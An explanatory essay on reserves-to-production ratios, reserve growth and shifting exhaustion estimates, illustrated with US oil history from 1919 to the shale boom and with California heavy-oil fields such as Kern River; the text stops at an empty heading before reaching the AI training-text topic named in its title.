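# Reserves-to-production ratios, reserve growth and exhaustion dates that keep moving, from oil and phosphate to AI training text

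## What a reserves-to-production ratio measures

A reserves-to-production ratio (R/P) compares the stock of a natural resource that producers know they can extract at a profit with the amount they extract in a year. Statisticians take the reserves that remain at the end of a year and divide them by that year's production:

R/P = reserves at the end of the year ÷ production during the year

A reserves-to-production ratio for oil divides reserves in barrels by production in barrels per year, which gives a number of years. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2025* (2025), an annual compilation of energy data, describes the result as the time the remaining reserves would last if production continued at the same rate. Readers often overlook that condition and take the number as the years left until the resource runs out.

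The United States shows how wrong that reading can be. At the end of 2014 the country had 39,933 million barrels of proved oil reserves and had produced 3,200 million barrels that year, a ratio of 12.5 years. Over the next ten years it produced 40,677 million barrels, more than all the reserves it started with. At the end of 2024 it still had 45,951 million barrels, a ratio of 9.6 years. These figures come from *U.S. Crude Oil and Natural Gas Proved Reserves, Year-end 2024*, the annual survey by the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA).

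World oil output has similarly risen for a century without the ratio falling steadily toward zero. Forecasters have since applied the same kind of arithmetic to the human-written text that AI companies use to train language models. The exhaustion date for that text, the year it is projected to run out, has also moved once already. How useful such a date is depends first on what counts as a reserve.

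### Reserves and resources

Reserves are the part of a known deposit that someone can extract at a profit with present technology, prices and permissions. Resources are much larger and include all the material geologists think worth counting, even if it is undiscovered or nobody could yet sell it at a profit. In a 1972 article, Vincent McKelvey, then director of the US Geological Survey, set out a way to classify the two, and the Bureau of Land Management's *Classification of Mineral Reserves and Resources* recommended the article to minerals specialists.

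The McKelvey diagram is a box. Geological certainty increases toward the left, profitability increases toward the top, and reserves occupy the top left corner. The U.S. Bureau of Mines and U.S. Geological Survey's *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980) gave the compartments these names, slightly simplified here:

| | Measured or indicated | Inferred | Undiscovered |
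|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable now | Reserves | Inferred reserves | Hypothetical or speculative resources |
| Borderline | Marginal reserves | Inferred marginal reserves | Hypothetical or speculative resources |
| Unprofitable now | Subeconomic resources | Inferred subeconomic resources | Hypothetical or speculative resources |

The columns depend on how closely geologists have sampled the ore. They call ore "measured" when the samples are close enough together that they know its size, shape and metal content well. "Indicated" ore has samples farther apart, but close enough to assume that the ore continues between them. "Inferred" ore lies beyond that, where the geology suggests that the ore continues but there may be no samples.

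Suppose geologists suspect there is a copper deposit beside a working mine. It starts on the right of the box as a hypothetical resource, because it resembles known ore in the same district. If a few drill holes strike copper, it becomes an inferred resource. Once the holes are close enough together, it becomes an indicated resource. If the copper can also be mined at a profit, it counts as reserves, even though the amount in the ground hasn't changed.

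Drilling is expensive, so companies drill only as far ahead as their business requires. The U.S. Geological Survey describes reserves as "a working inventory" of mining companies' supplies, whose size depends on drilling costs, taxes, prices and demand. Visualizing Energy's *Is the reserve-to-production ratio for fossil fuels a meaningful indicator?* says oil companies are comfortable with an inventory equal to 10 to 15 years of output.

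Prices move a deposit up and down the box. With mined ores they act through the cut-off grade, the lowest metal content at which a ton of rock repays the cost of mining and processing it. In its simplest form:

cut-off grade = cost per ton of ore ÷ (price per ton of metal × share of the metal recovered)

In the imaginary deposit, mining and processing cost $30 per metric ton of ore, copper sells for $8,000 a ton, and the mill recovers 90% of the metal. The cut-off grade is 30 ÷ (8,000 × 0.9), or 0.42%. The deposit holds 100 million tons of ore at each of three grades, 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.35% copper. Only the two richer grades are above the cut-off, so reserves are 1.17 million tons of recoverable copper. If the price drops to $6,000, the cut-off rises to 0.56%, only the richest grade counts, and reserves shrink to 0.72 million tons. At $10,000, the cut-off is 0.33%, all three grades count, and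 reserves are 1.49 million tons. Cheaper processing would also lower the cut-off and could increase reserves.

Oil companies make the same adjustment, although oil has no grade in this sense. Grape (2025), in *U.S. proved reserves fell in 2023 from 2022 record*, reports that American operators cut their proved reserves in response to falling prices. But the EIA found that Alaska's oil reserves rose from 3.0 to 3.1 billion barrels in 2024, even though prices had fallen for a second year, because companies were exploring and developing more there.

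The effect of a refused permit on reserves depends on the classification rules. Under the 1980 American scheme for minerals, statisticians keep the ore in the same category but label it "restricted reserves". Oil industry rules are stricter. A company can count oil as reserves only if it has evidence that legal, environmental and government approvals are in place or on their way.

### Proved, probable and possible

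That stricter rule comes from the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), a classification widely used internationally. Evaluators who follow it assess the chance that a project will go ahead separately from the amount of oil it will yield if it does.

Oil in a known field counts as reserves only if it belongs to a project that the company firmly intends to develop. The company needs a feasible plan, probable finance, a market, access to transport and a return that meets its own investment criteria, and development should normally start within five years. Oil in known fields that fails this test counts as contingent resources, and undiscovered oil counts as prospective resources. If commercial conditions change and a project is at significant risk of not proceeding, its oil must return to contingent resources.

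For the amount, engineers give a low, a best and a high estimate, known as 1P, 2P and 3P. PetroWiki's *Petroleum Resources Management System*, an online copy of the same rules, gives the probabilities that go with them:

- **1P**, proved reserves: at least a 90% chance that the amount recovered will equal or exceed the estimate.
- **2P**, proved plus probable reserves: at least a 50% chance.
- **3P**, proved plus probable plus possible reserves: at least a 10% chance.

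Each estimate includes the one before it. A field with a 1P of 60 million barrels, a 2P of 100 million and a 3P of 160 million has 40 million barrels of probable reserves and 60 million of possible reserves.

The choice among them affects how reserves appear to change over time. If a proved (1P) estimate has a 90% chance of being too low, most fields will turn out to hold more than their owners first booked, and proved reserves will tend to rise as evidence comes in, even without new discoveries or better techniques. Well-made 2P estimates should need correcting downward about as often as upward. The difference grows when fields are added together. If the errors in a hundred fields are independent, the chance that the fields' combined reserves will exceed the sum of their 1P estimates is far above 90%.

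Published R/P ratios for oil normally use proved reserves, but some countries' figures may not meet the 90% test. The Energy Institute compiles its world series from official and third-party data, and warns that the series does not necessarily meet the definitions companies must follow.

To separate real depletion from changes in the estimates, analysts also track a field's estimated ultimate recovery, which is what it has produced so far plus what they still expect it to produce. Production alone doesn't change this total, because it only moves barrels from the second part to the first. Reserve growth is the rise in the total over time for fields already discovered. It can come from better knowledge of the field or from a higher recovery factor, the share of the oil in a reservoir that producers can bring to the surface. California's old heavy-oil fields grew this way for decades.

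### The ledger

Reserves obey a simple identity:

next year's reserves = this year's reserves + additions − production

Additions here means everything that enters or leaves the stock other than production: new discoveries, reserve growth and reclassification. They can be negative. The EIA figures for the United States in 2024, in millions of barrels, make up such a ledger:

| Entry | Million barrels |
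|---|---|
| Proved reserves, end of 2023 | 46,422 |
| Extensions and discoveries | +5,145 |
| Revisions and other changes | −3,845 |
| Acquisitions minus divestitures | +3,036 |
| Production | −4,806 |
| Proved reserves, end of 2024 | 45,951 |

The entries differ from the closing total by one because of rounding. Additions were about 4,335 million barrels, or 90% of production, so the stock shrank by 1%. The acquisitions line looks odd in a national account, because selling a field from one company to another creates no oil. Since the agency calculates the revisions line as a balancing item, it is safer to read the two lines together, as a net loss of about 800 million barrels.

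Revisions can outweigh all other changes in reserves. In 2020, when the pandemic had depressed demand and prices, they removed 8,382 million barrels from US reserves, twice that year's production. Reserves rose by 6,206 million barrels the next year. The ratio changed little, falling from 10.5 years to 9.2 and then rising to 10.8.

The U.S. Geological Survey puts world copper reserves at about 280 million metric tons in 1970 and 980 million in 2024, with 712 million tons mined in between. Additions to reserves must therefore have totaled about 1,410 million tons, roughly two tons for every ton mined. The 1970 estimate of the world's total copper resources, discovered and undiscovered, was 1,600 million tons. Copper mined since then and present reserves already add up to 1,692 million tons, so that estimate was too low, as was the 1970 estimate of reserves.

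How large do additions have to be to keep the ratio steady? Let R be reserves, P a year's production and A the year's additions, and let production grow at a rate g. If R/P is to stay the same, reserves have to grow at the rate g too, which means an increase of gR over the year. By the ledger, the increase is also A − P. Setting the two equal and dividing by P gives

A/P = 1 + g(R/P)

The 1 replaces what producers took out. The second term enlarges the stock in step with the larger output it has to support. For a ratio of 50 years and growth of 1% a year, additions must be 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5 times production, or three barrels added for every two extracted. (With year-end reserves and annual steps the exact figure is 1.495.)

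Keeping the ratio at 50 while output grows 1% a year is difficult. After fifty years, producers would have extracted about 65 times the first year's output, which is 30% more than their original reserves, and their remaining reserves would be 65% larger than at the start. If they only replaced what they extracted each year, reserves would stay level while output rose, and the ratio would fall from 50 to about 45 in a decade.

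When production is growing, a lower ratio can be maintained with smaller additions relative to production. At a ratio of 10 and the same 1% growth, additions need to be only 1.1 times production. If production is falling, g is negative and additions can be smaller than production. With a ratio of 10 and output shrinking by 5% a year, replacing half of production is enough to hold the ratio at 10. A steady ratio can therefore occur in either a growing or a shrinking industry.

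### How long a fixed stock lasts

Set additions to zero and the ledger becomes a real countdown. With level production the stock lasts exactly R/P years, its static lifetime. With production growing continuously at rate g, the total extracted over T years is P(e^(gT) − 1)/g. The stock runs out when this total equals R, and solving for T gives the exponential lifetime:

T = ln(1 + g·R/P)/g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a ratio of 50 and growth of 2% a year, T is ln(2)/0.02, or about 35 years. Growth of 5% shortens T to 25 years. If production falls by 1% a year, the same stock lasts 69 years. If it falls by 2% a year or more, the stock never runs out, because total future production is no more than the stock.

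In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and colleagues printed this formula under a table of nineteen minerals and fuels. They called R/P the static index and T the exponential index, and added a column for the exponential index with five times the known reserves. For petroleum, the table lists reserves of 455 billion barrels and a static index of 31 years. They assumed that use would grow at 3.9% a year, the average of the projections they took from the US Bureau of Mines. At that rate, the table gives an exponential index of 20 years, or 50 years with five times the reserves. Both figures agree with the formula, which gives 20.3 and 50.1.

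The row also came with a low and a high projection of growth, 2.9% and 4.9%. Putting those through the same formula shows how the stock and the growth rate interact:

| Petroleum stock | No growth | 2.9% growth | 3.9% growth | 4.9% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known reserves in 1970 | 31 years | 22 years | 20 years | 19 years |
| Five times those reserves | 155 years | 59 years | 50 years | 44 years |

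If consumption stays constant, four extra stocks the size of the first add 124 years, but if it grows 3.9% a year, they add 30. Doubling a stock of any size adds at most the time consumption takes to double, which is about 18 years at 3.9% growth. For the fivefold stock, an error of one percentage point in the growth rate shifts the exhaustion date by six to nine years.

Meadows and her co-authors introduced the exponential index to show that the static one is "a rather misleading measure of resource availability". They did not offer either index as a forecast of when a material would run out, and wrote that actual availability would depend on factors too complicated for either to express, such as ore grades, costs, new technology and substitution. When they put some of those factors into a computer model, a resource like chromium, with a static index of about 400 years and an exponential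 index of 95, stayed in production for 125 years. Doubling its reserves extended that to 145. They described even the model's output as prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word".

Readers have disagreed about the table ever since. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* gives the static column's figures as depletion times for known reserves, with copper gone in 36 years and mercury in 13. The French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici, in a commentary headed *The limits to growth*, replies that the petroleum entry only recorded what people knew at the time, and that nobody takes an oil company with 40 years of reserves to be predicting the end of oil in 40 years. The book's text supports Jancovici on oil, but some passages encourage the other reading. It described the exponential index as the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth continued, and said that copper "would actually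 last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. It also made one firm claim about the future, that if demand kept growing exponentially, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly within a hundred years, whatever anyone discovered or invented.

Their copper row lists a stock of 308 million tons, evidently short tons, which equals the 280 million metric tons that the U.S. Geological Survey gives for 1970. With use growing at 4.6% a year, five times that amount, or 1,400 million metric tons, would have lasted 48 years, until 2018. By 2024 the world had mined about half of it. Use had grown more slowly than projected, and companies had meanwhile added to the reserves, which the formula treats as fixed.

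## United States oil since 1919

In 1919 David White, chief geologist of the U.S. Geological Survey, estimated that the United States had about 6.74 billion barrels of oil left in the ground. American wells produced about 350 million barrels a year, and Americans used about 400 million. White (1919), in *The Unmined Supply of Petroleum in the United States*, called the estimate "distinctly conservative" but did not expect the amount eventually recovered to exceed it by very much.

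At 1919 rates, 6.74 billion barrels would have covered 19 years of production or 17 years of consumption. A newspaper item of the time was headlined *Oil for Sixteen Years*. White's summary of the paper gives no date of exhaustion, though later writers often credit White with forecasting that the oil would be gone in nine years. White thought companies could not extract the oil that quickly, because many of the pools would take more than twenty years to find. White expected output to peak within five years, possibly within two, and then decline for as long as seventy-five years. Porter (1995), in *Are We Running Out of Oil?*, a study for the American Petroleum Institute, writes that White expected exhaustion in the early 1920s, roughly when White expected the peak.

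US oil production did not peak until 1970, and it later exceeded that level. From 1919 to 1993, the seventy-five years that White allowed for the decline, the country produced about 160 billion barrels, 24 times the estimate.

White's figure covered all the oil yet to be produced, including oil in undiscovered pools, so in modern terms it was a resource estimate. In 1921 the Geological Survey and the American Association of Petroleum Geologists made another such estimate, of 9.2 billion barrels. They classed about 5 billion as "oil in sight" and the rest as prospective and possible, a category they judged "absolutely speculative and hazardous". By the end of 1945 the country had produced another 26 billion barrels.

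Official estimates became far larger after the Second World War. Porter reports that in 1956 the Department of the Interior expected the country to produce 300 billion barrels in all, including the 55 billion already produced. The Geological Survey's 1961 estimate was 590 billion. Cumulative production has since reached about 253 billion barrels, and companies hold another 46 billion as proved reserves. Together these about equal the Interior Department's estimate but are only about half the Survey's.

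### The ratio since 1900

The American Petroleum Institute published its first estimate of proved reserves in 1925 and deliberately left undiscovered oil out of it. The EIA's *Crude Oil Proved Reserves, Reserves Changes, and Production* has figures from 1899, so the earliest are reconstructions. Its *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* has output from 1859. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio:

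| Year | Proved reserves (billion barrels) | Output (billion barrels) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 46 |
| 1910 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 21 |
| 1920 | 7.2 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 1930 | 13.6 | 0.90 | 15 |
| 1940 | 19.0 | 1.35 | 14 |
| 1950 | 25.3 | 1.97 | 13 |
| 1960 | 31.6 | 2.57 | 12 |
| 1970 | 39.0 | 3.52 | 11 |
| 1980 | 29.8 | 3.15 | 9 |
| 1990 | 26.3 | 2.68 | 10 |
| 2000 | 22.0 | 2.13 | 10 |
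| 2010 | 25.2 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 2020 | 38.2 | 4.15 | 9 |
| 2024 | 46.0 | 4.81 | 10 |

(From 2010 the reserves include lease condensate, a light oil that comes up with natural gas. Before that the output figures include it and the reserves do not, which makes the ratio slightly too low.)

The reserves-to-production ratio fell steeply between 1900 and 1920, when output grew sevenfold. Since then it has stayed between about 8 and 17 years. It fell by roughly a year per decade until 1980, whereas a countdown from the 1920 figure would have reached zero in 1936.

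The proved reserves that the series gives for 1920 are larger than White's estimate of all the oil left in the country, including undiscovered pools. His estimate was about the size of the industry's working stock.

At the end of 1965, US companies had proved reserves of 31.4 billion barrels of oil, according to the EIA's *Crude Oil, Natural Gas, and Natural Gas Liquids Proved Reserves*. By the end of 2013 they had produced about 130 billion barrels and still had 36.5 billion, so they must have added about 135 billion. (Some versions of this calculation give 163 billion barrels produced by 2013, 44 billion left and 176 billion added, which is roughly the result if natural gas liquids are counted as oil.) By the end of 2024, companies had produced 174 billion barrels since 1965 and had reserves of 46.0 billion. They had therefore added about 188 billion barrels over the 59 years, six times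 the reserves they started with.

### Reserves as inventory

In 1934 the U.S. Geological Survey described petroleum reserves as "irreplaceable", meaning the oil in the rock, which does not come back. Morris Adelman, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves* (1994), "Nobody 'finds' a reserve, just as nobody finds a factory." By reserves he meant the barrels that companies have drilled for and connected to a pipeline. He called them "renewable and constantly renewed" because companies can make more of them as long as it is profitable.

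Adelman's figures for 1992 explain why companies stop at about ten years' worth. A barrel of American oil sold for $15.99 at the well, which left $10.68 after operating costs, royalties and taxes. Developing a new barrel, by drilling and equipping a well, cost $2.87. Anyone who could have sold that barrel the same day would have made a large profit. But a well produces its oil slowly, and at the rates of the time an owner waited about 6.6 years for half of it. Buyers took the wait into account and paid only $4.71 for a developed barrel still in the ground. Those prices imply a return of 13.3% a year, so a barrel that will sell in t years is worth

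value today = $10.68 ÷ 1.133^t

A barrel produced after 6.6 years is worth about $4.70. After 10.5 years it is worth $2.87, which only just covers the cost of development. After 20 years it is worth 88 cents, so a company that spent $2.87 to prove it would lose more than two-thirds of its money. The calculation assumes a level oil price and leaves out the cost of finding the field. Including that cost would make companies stop proving reserves even sooner.

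Companies have some idea where the later oil will come from, because much of it is in fields they already operate. Of the 19 billion barrels that Adelman counts as added between 1966 and 1977, 17 billion were in fields discovered before 1966. Porter traces part of this to better recovery. In 1966 engineers expected to recover 29.5% of the oil in the known fields of the Lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii). By 1979 they expected to recover 32.1% from the same fields, and that small increase accounted for more than half of the reserves added there over the period.

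Peter McCabe, a geologist at the U.S. Geological Survey, reached the same view of reserves from the historical record. McCabe (1998), in *Energy Resources*, found that American crude reserves had equaled 10 to 14 years' supply for most of the century. McCabe argued that dividing reserves by annual consumption to learn how long the oil will last is circular, because companies replenish reserves as they use them. Broader estimates of American oil resources have the same problem. For fifty years they had equaled about 60 to 70 years' supply, because estimators had also kept adding to them.

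Regulation has also affected the ratio. Before about 1930 companies drained a new field as fast as they could. Engineers then learned that slower production left less oil behind, and many states began to limit output. Some also did so to keep output in line with demand. Zapp (1962), in *Future Petroleum Producing Capacity of the United States*, a Geological Survey bulletin, pointed out that such limits raise reserves relative to production. At the start of 1957 American wells could have produced about 9.9 million barrels a day. Reserves of 30.4 billion barrels would have lasted a little over 8 years at that rate, but nearly 12 at the actual rate of production.

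### Falling output, steady ratio

American oil output fell 48%, from 3.52 billion barrels in 1970 to 1.83 billion in 2008. Reserves fell 51%, from 39.0 to 19.1 billion barrels. The reserves-to-production ratio went from 11.1 years to 10.4, or to 11.2 if the 2008 reserves include condensate.

Dividing the ledger at 1970 and 2008 brings out the difference between these years and those on either side, in billions of barrels:

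| Period | Reserves at start | Additions | Production | Reserves at end | Additions as share of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 31.4 | 24.1 | 16.5 | 39.0 | 146% |
| 1971–2008 | 39.0 | 83.8 | 102.2 | 20.6 | 82% |
| 2009–2024 | 20.6 | 80.4 | 55.0 | 46.0 | 146% |
| Whole period | 31.4 | 188.3 | 173.7 | 46.0 | 108% |

(The reserves include condensate from 2008, which raises additions in the middle period by about 1.4 billion barrels.)

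For 38 years companies replaced about four of every five barrels they extracted. This kept the reserves-to-production ratio level because output was falling by 1.7% a year. Adelman was right that American reserves outside Alaska had turned over ten times between 1930 and 1990, but by the end of that period the industry was in decline.

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, had forecast the decline in 1956. He drew a bell-shaped curve for American output, assumed that the Lower 48 states would ultimately produce 150 billion barrels, or at most 200 billion, and concluded that output would peak between 1965 and 1970. Many in industry, government and universities ridiculed the forecast. Official estimators had been too pessimistic for half a century, and Hubbert seemed to be repeating their mistake.

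Zapp's bulletin carefully set out the opposing view. Zapp considered proved reserves a poor basis for forecasts, because companies nearly always revised their early figures for a pool upward. Drillers had explored only a small part of the promising rock, and their success rate was holding up. Zapp therefore expected that undiscovered oil would not limit producing capacity for "10-20 years, at least, and probably for a much longer time". If demand justified another expansion of drilling like the one since the war, capacity could grow as it had before.

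Output peaked eight years later. Vincent McKelvey, whose diagram separates reserves from resources, had sided with Zapp. The article *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* recounts a bitter public dispute in which McKelvey's Geological Survey put domestic oil at up to 590 billion barrels, enough to last beyond the end of the century. In the mid-1970s the Survey cut its estimates by about half.

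Critics have disputed how far geology caused the peak. Adelman and Lynch (1997), in *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism*, asked whether American output fell because the oil was running out or because cheaper imports had become freely available. Either cause fits the inventory account, since companies invest less at home when oil is cheaper abroad.

The price shocks of the 1970s help test whether cheap imports alone explain the decline in output. If they did, much higher prices should have reversed it. Production rose in the early 1980s, after the government lifted price controls, but the 3.27 billion barrels produced in 1985 were still 7% below the 1970 peak. Prices then collapsed and the decline resumed. The test is imperfect because a windfall tax kept part of the higher price from producers. Still, with the fields and methods they had, American companies could not get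 back to 1970 output even when oil was expensive.

Hubbert got the date of the peak right but was much too pessimistic about later production, so his success was narrower than admirers made it sound. IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* notes that the peak was nearly 20% higher than his curve. By 1993 the Lower 48 had produced more than the 150 billion barrels that Hubbert had first expected them ever to produce. Adelman and Lynch put 1996 output at about twice his forecast.

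### Shale oil

The recovery came from shale, which companies had been unable to exploit on a large scale. Shale can hold liquid oil so tightly that little flows into an ordinary well. Companies learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid, which opens paths for the oil. When White mentioned shale as a future source in 1919, and when Adelman and Lynch wrote in 1997 that shale oil "has gone nowhere", they meant oil shale, a different rock that has to be heated before it yields any oil.

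Output began to rise in 2009 and passed the 1970 peak in 2018. Deming, in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (2023), considers that this recovery effectively falsified Hubbert's theory. The EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) puts 2025 output at 13.6 million barrels a day, which is 41% more than in 1970. Crude reserves exceeded their 1970 record at the end of 2017.

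In 2024 output was 2.6 times that of 2008 and reserves were 2.2 times as large. Because output grew faster than reserves, the ratio fell from 11.2 years to 9.6. Judged by the ratio alone, the industry would have seemed slightly better supplied at its low point in 2008 than in the middle of a boom in 2024.

The EIA's 2024 survey makes it possible to separate shale from the rest:

| 2024 | Reserves (billion barrels) | Output (billion barrels) | R/P (years) |
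|---|---|---|---|
| Shale | 27.5 | 2.99 | 9.2 |
| All other oil | 18.4 | 1.81 | 10.2 |

The second row is close to the figures for the whole country in 2008, when reserves were 20.6 billion barrels and annual output was 1.83 billion. Nearly all the growth since then has come from shale, and 63% of the shale reserves are in one group of formations in Texas and New Mexico. Output of non-shale oil is still far below its 1970 level.

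People who expected American oil to be depleted made the mistake of treating an estimate based on the methods of their time as a fixed stock. White did this in 1919, and Hubbert did it later with far better data. They were right that production from a given set of fields, worked in a given way, eventually declines. Their forecasts failed because companies kept finding other fields and other ways of working them.

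Those who dismissed depletion had a better explanation of why the ratio did not fall steadily toward zero, but they could not use it to predict whether output would grow. The decline that followed the 1970 peak did not end until 2008, and output did not pass that peak until 2018. Adelman and Lynch themselves wrote that no law guaranteed that new knowledge would continue to offset depletion.

In 2023 and 2024 companies again added less oil to their reserves than they extracted, replacing 75% of production. Reserves fell 5% from their 2022 level while output rose 10%. Oil prices also fell in both years, so these figures do not show whether shale has begun the kind of decline that older fields went through after 1970.

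## California's old heavy-oil fields

Almost half the oil that companies added to proved US reserves in 1997 came from old fields in California, according to *Growth History of Oil Reserves in Major California Oil Fields* (Tennyson, 2005). Drillers found those fields between about 1890 and 1930. Most contain heavy oil, which is dense and thick, and moves slowly through rock.

A field's reserves are the part of its estimated ultimate recovery that is still in the ground. They can grow after decades of pumping because that total depends on two quantities, and either can rise:

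estimated ultimate recovery = oil in place × recovery factor

Oil in place is everything in the rock, including the oil that will never come out. Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth*, divide the causes of growth into geological, technological and definitional. Geological growth means that engineers learn there is more oil in place, for example by finding another pool beside the first. Technological growth means that they can recover a larger share of it. The figures below, in millions of barrels, are for an imaginary field:

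| | Oil in place | Recovery factor | Ultimate recovery | Already produced | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| After finding another pool | 1,200 | 20% | 240 | 150 | 90 |
| After improving recovery instead | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 150 | 150 |

Raising recovery by ten percentage points triples the reserves, because the field has already produced most of the oil its owner first expected to recover.

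Definitional growth changes only the published number. If the owner of the imaginary field began to report 40 million barrels of probable reserves along with the proved ones, its reported reserves would rise from 50 to 90 million. Definitions can also reduce the number, as in 2004, when Royal Dutch Shell moved part of its reserves out of the proved category. Its share price fell at once, and several senior executives resigned.

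Thompson and colleagues concluded that cautious reporting is not the main cause of reserve growth, partly because reserve estimates for large British offshore fields also grew, even though those estimates appear to have included probable reserves. But they found the data too poor to say how much each cause contributes. Kern River, the most famous example of reserve growth, has enough published figures for a rough estimate of each cause's contribution there.

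### Kern River

Takahashi and Gautier write in *A Brief History of Oil and Gas Exploration* that Milton McWhorter struck oil at Kern River in May 1899, boring into a river bank near Bakersfield with a hand auger. Four years later the field was the most productive in the United States, with 17 million barrels a year. Its output then declined for about sixty years.

The oil-bearing sand is porous and lets fluids through easily, but the oil is very thick. Swartz, Knauer and colleagues (2008), in *Kern River Field*, give its average viscosity as 4,000 centipoise at the reservoir's original temperature, about 4,000 times that of water. The sand is shallow, starting 100 to 1,000 feet down, so there was little natural pressure to push the oil out. *Oil Depletion and the Energy Efficiency of Oil Production* notes that nobody drilled a gusher there. A reader's letter in Oil & Gas Journal's *Calculating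 crude oil reserves* (2004) cites an early estimate that the field held 4.5 billion barrels, of which engineers expected to recover about 5%.

People who argue that oil reserves are not a fixed stock often cite a later estimate that Kern River had 54 million barrels left in 1942. The claim goes back at least to Adelman's 1994 paper, which gives no source for it. Adelman wrote that the field produced 736 million barrels over the next 44 years and still had 970 million left. He attributed the difference to new knowledge about the field, which had not itself changed.

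Adelman called such examples "unusual", but other writers dropped that caution when they repeated the story. Leonardo Maugeri, an executive at the Italian oil company Eni, took the figures from a book of Adelman's and called Kern River "but one of hundreds of cases" in a *Science* article, reprinted in Resilience's *Oil* (2004). *Kern River and Hydraulic Fracturing*, a page by the advocacy group Center for Industrial Progress, says that by 2000 the field had also produced almost twice the 1986 estimate. The page seems to compare all the oil produced since 1899, 1.76 billion barrels, with the 970 million barrels of reserves that engineers estimated remained in 1986. Only about 740 million of the 1.76 billion barrels came after 1986, less than the estimate.

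The 1942 figure of 54 million barrels seems plausible, although the main sources that Tennyson lists for California's reserves skip from 1939 to 1946 and so can't confirm it. Just before large-scale steam injection, the field produced about 19,000 barrels a day. At that rate, the reserves would last about eight years, a normal inventory for an American oil company. The figure probably described what the existing wells could produce by existing methods, and companies then changed both the wells and the methods.

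### How steam thins the oil

The speed at which oil moves through rock follows Darcy's law:

flow ∝ permeability × pressure gradient ÷ viscosity

Permeability measures how easily fluids pass through the rock, and the pressure gradient is how steeply the pressure falls toward the well. Companies can do little to change a sand's permeability, but heat makes heavy oil much less viscous. If steam reduces the viscosity from 4,000 centipoise to 40, the same pressure gradient moves the oil 100 times as fast.

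Companies inject the steam in two ways. In cyclic steaming, or "huff and puff", they send steam down a well, let the heat spread, and then pump oil from the same well. This warms only the sand around each well. In a steam flood, they inject steam continuously through some wells to heat the oil and drive it toward other wells. Kern River's operators began cyclic steaming in 1958 and steam flooding in 1963. By the mid-1980s the field was producing more than 142,000 barrels a day, about three times its 1903 rate.

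The effect on the recovery factor is easy to work out if the field originally held 3.5 billion barrels, the estimate that Swartz and colleagues give. In millions of barrels:

| Year | Already produced | Reserves | Ultimate recovery | Recovery factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 280 | 54 | 334 | 10% |
| 1986 | 1,016 | 970 | 1,986 | 57% |
| 2006 | about 2,000 | about 450 | 2,451 | 70% |

The last total comes from a 2012 USGS assessment, which put the oil in place at 3.4 to 4.2 billion barrels. At 4.2 billion, the recovery factor would have risen from 8% to 58%. *Kern River Field* (Coburn, 1993) gives 4 billion. All these figures are below the 4.5 billion in the reader's letter, so Kern River probably did not grow because geologists discovered that it held more oil. Nearly all the growth came from a higher recovery factor, unless the 1942 figure was artificially low.

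*Comments on Scientific American's "Squeezing more oil from the ground"* (Laherrère, 2009) replied to another article by Maugeri that opened with Kern River. Jean Laherrère, a French petroleum engineer, pointed out that the field had 500 producing wells in 1942 and 9,318 in 2007, and that US securities rules let companies report only the developed part of a field, even when they knew its full extent. In his view, much of the growth in reserves was oil that companies had always known about but could not report until they drilled for it.

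Laherrère dates those rules to 1977, so they cannot explain an estimate made in 1942, although engineers may already have followed a similar custom. A reporting rule also cannot explain why output rose sevenfold. The extra wells are a better objection, because companies drilled them in the same decades that they introduced steam, and Kern River's totals do not separate the two. Records from a larger field nearby come closer to separating the effect of steam from that of the extra wells.

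### Midway-Sunset

Midway-Sunset dates from the 1890s, and the first published estimate of its size, in the 1930s, was just under 1 billion barrels. The estimate grew for decades as drillers found new pools. Operators tried injecting steam in the early 1960s, and from the end of that decade their estimates rose much faster than they ever had from new pools. They added 500 million barrels to the estimate in 1991 and more than 700 million in 1999. California's regulators attributed 477 million of the 600 million barrels produced from 1988 to 1998 to steam injection and similar methods.

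Tennyson therefore credits steam with the growth, but better knowledge of how much oil was there probably explains part of the revisions of the 1990s. In 1990 the geologist R. B. Lennon estimated the oil in place at 4.4 billion barrels and expected companies to recover 2.25 billion, or 51%. Adding the two later revisions brings the recoverable total to about 3.45 billion. That would be 78% of Lennon's estimate of the oil in place, more than the 40–70% that Tennyson reports as typical for steamed reservoirs in the field. By 2012 the USGS had a middle estimate of 8 billion barrels in place for the field's main reservoirs, which puts recovery at 43%. The two estimates of oil in place may not cover exactly the same rock.

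At the Wilmington field, near Los Angeles, additional oil in place clearly added more to reserves than improved recovery did. Heavy pumping in the 1940s made the ground sink by about 30 feet, and operators began injecting water in 1953 to stop it. A seismic survey the next year showed that the oil-bearing structure continued for several miles under the sea, but local authorities would not allow drilling there until they were satisfied that the ground would not sink. Between 1952 and 1966 the field's estimated ultimate recovery rose from 1 billion barrels to almost 3 billion, mostly because of the offshore extension. In the older part of the field, water injection eventually added only about 300 million barrels, though engineers had projected 500 to 700 million.

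The estimate of South Belridge's recoverable oil grew because companies learned to extract oil they already knew about. Below the field's heavy oil lies diatomite, a rock made of the skeletons of microscopic algae, which yielded too little oil to be worth pumping until engineers found ways to fracture it in the 1970s. Injecting steam into the upper sands had already raised the estimate from 80 million barrels to about 400 million. Adding the diatomite raised it to 1.1 billion by 1990, and another decade of work on both layers raised it to 1.9 billion.

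### All 52 giant fields

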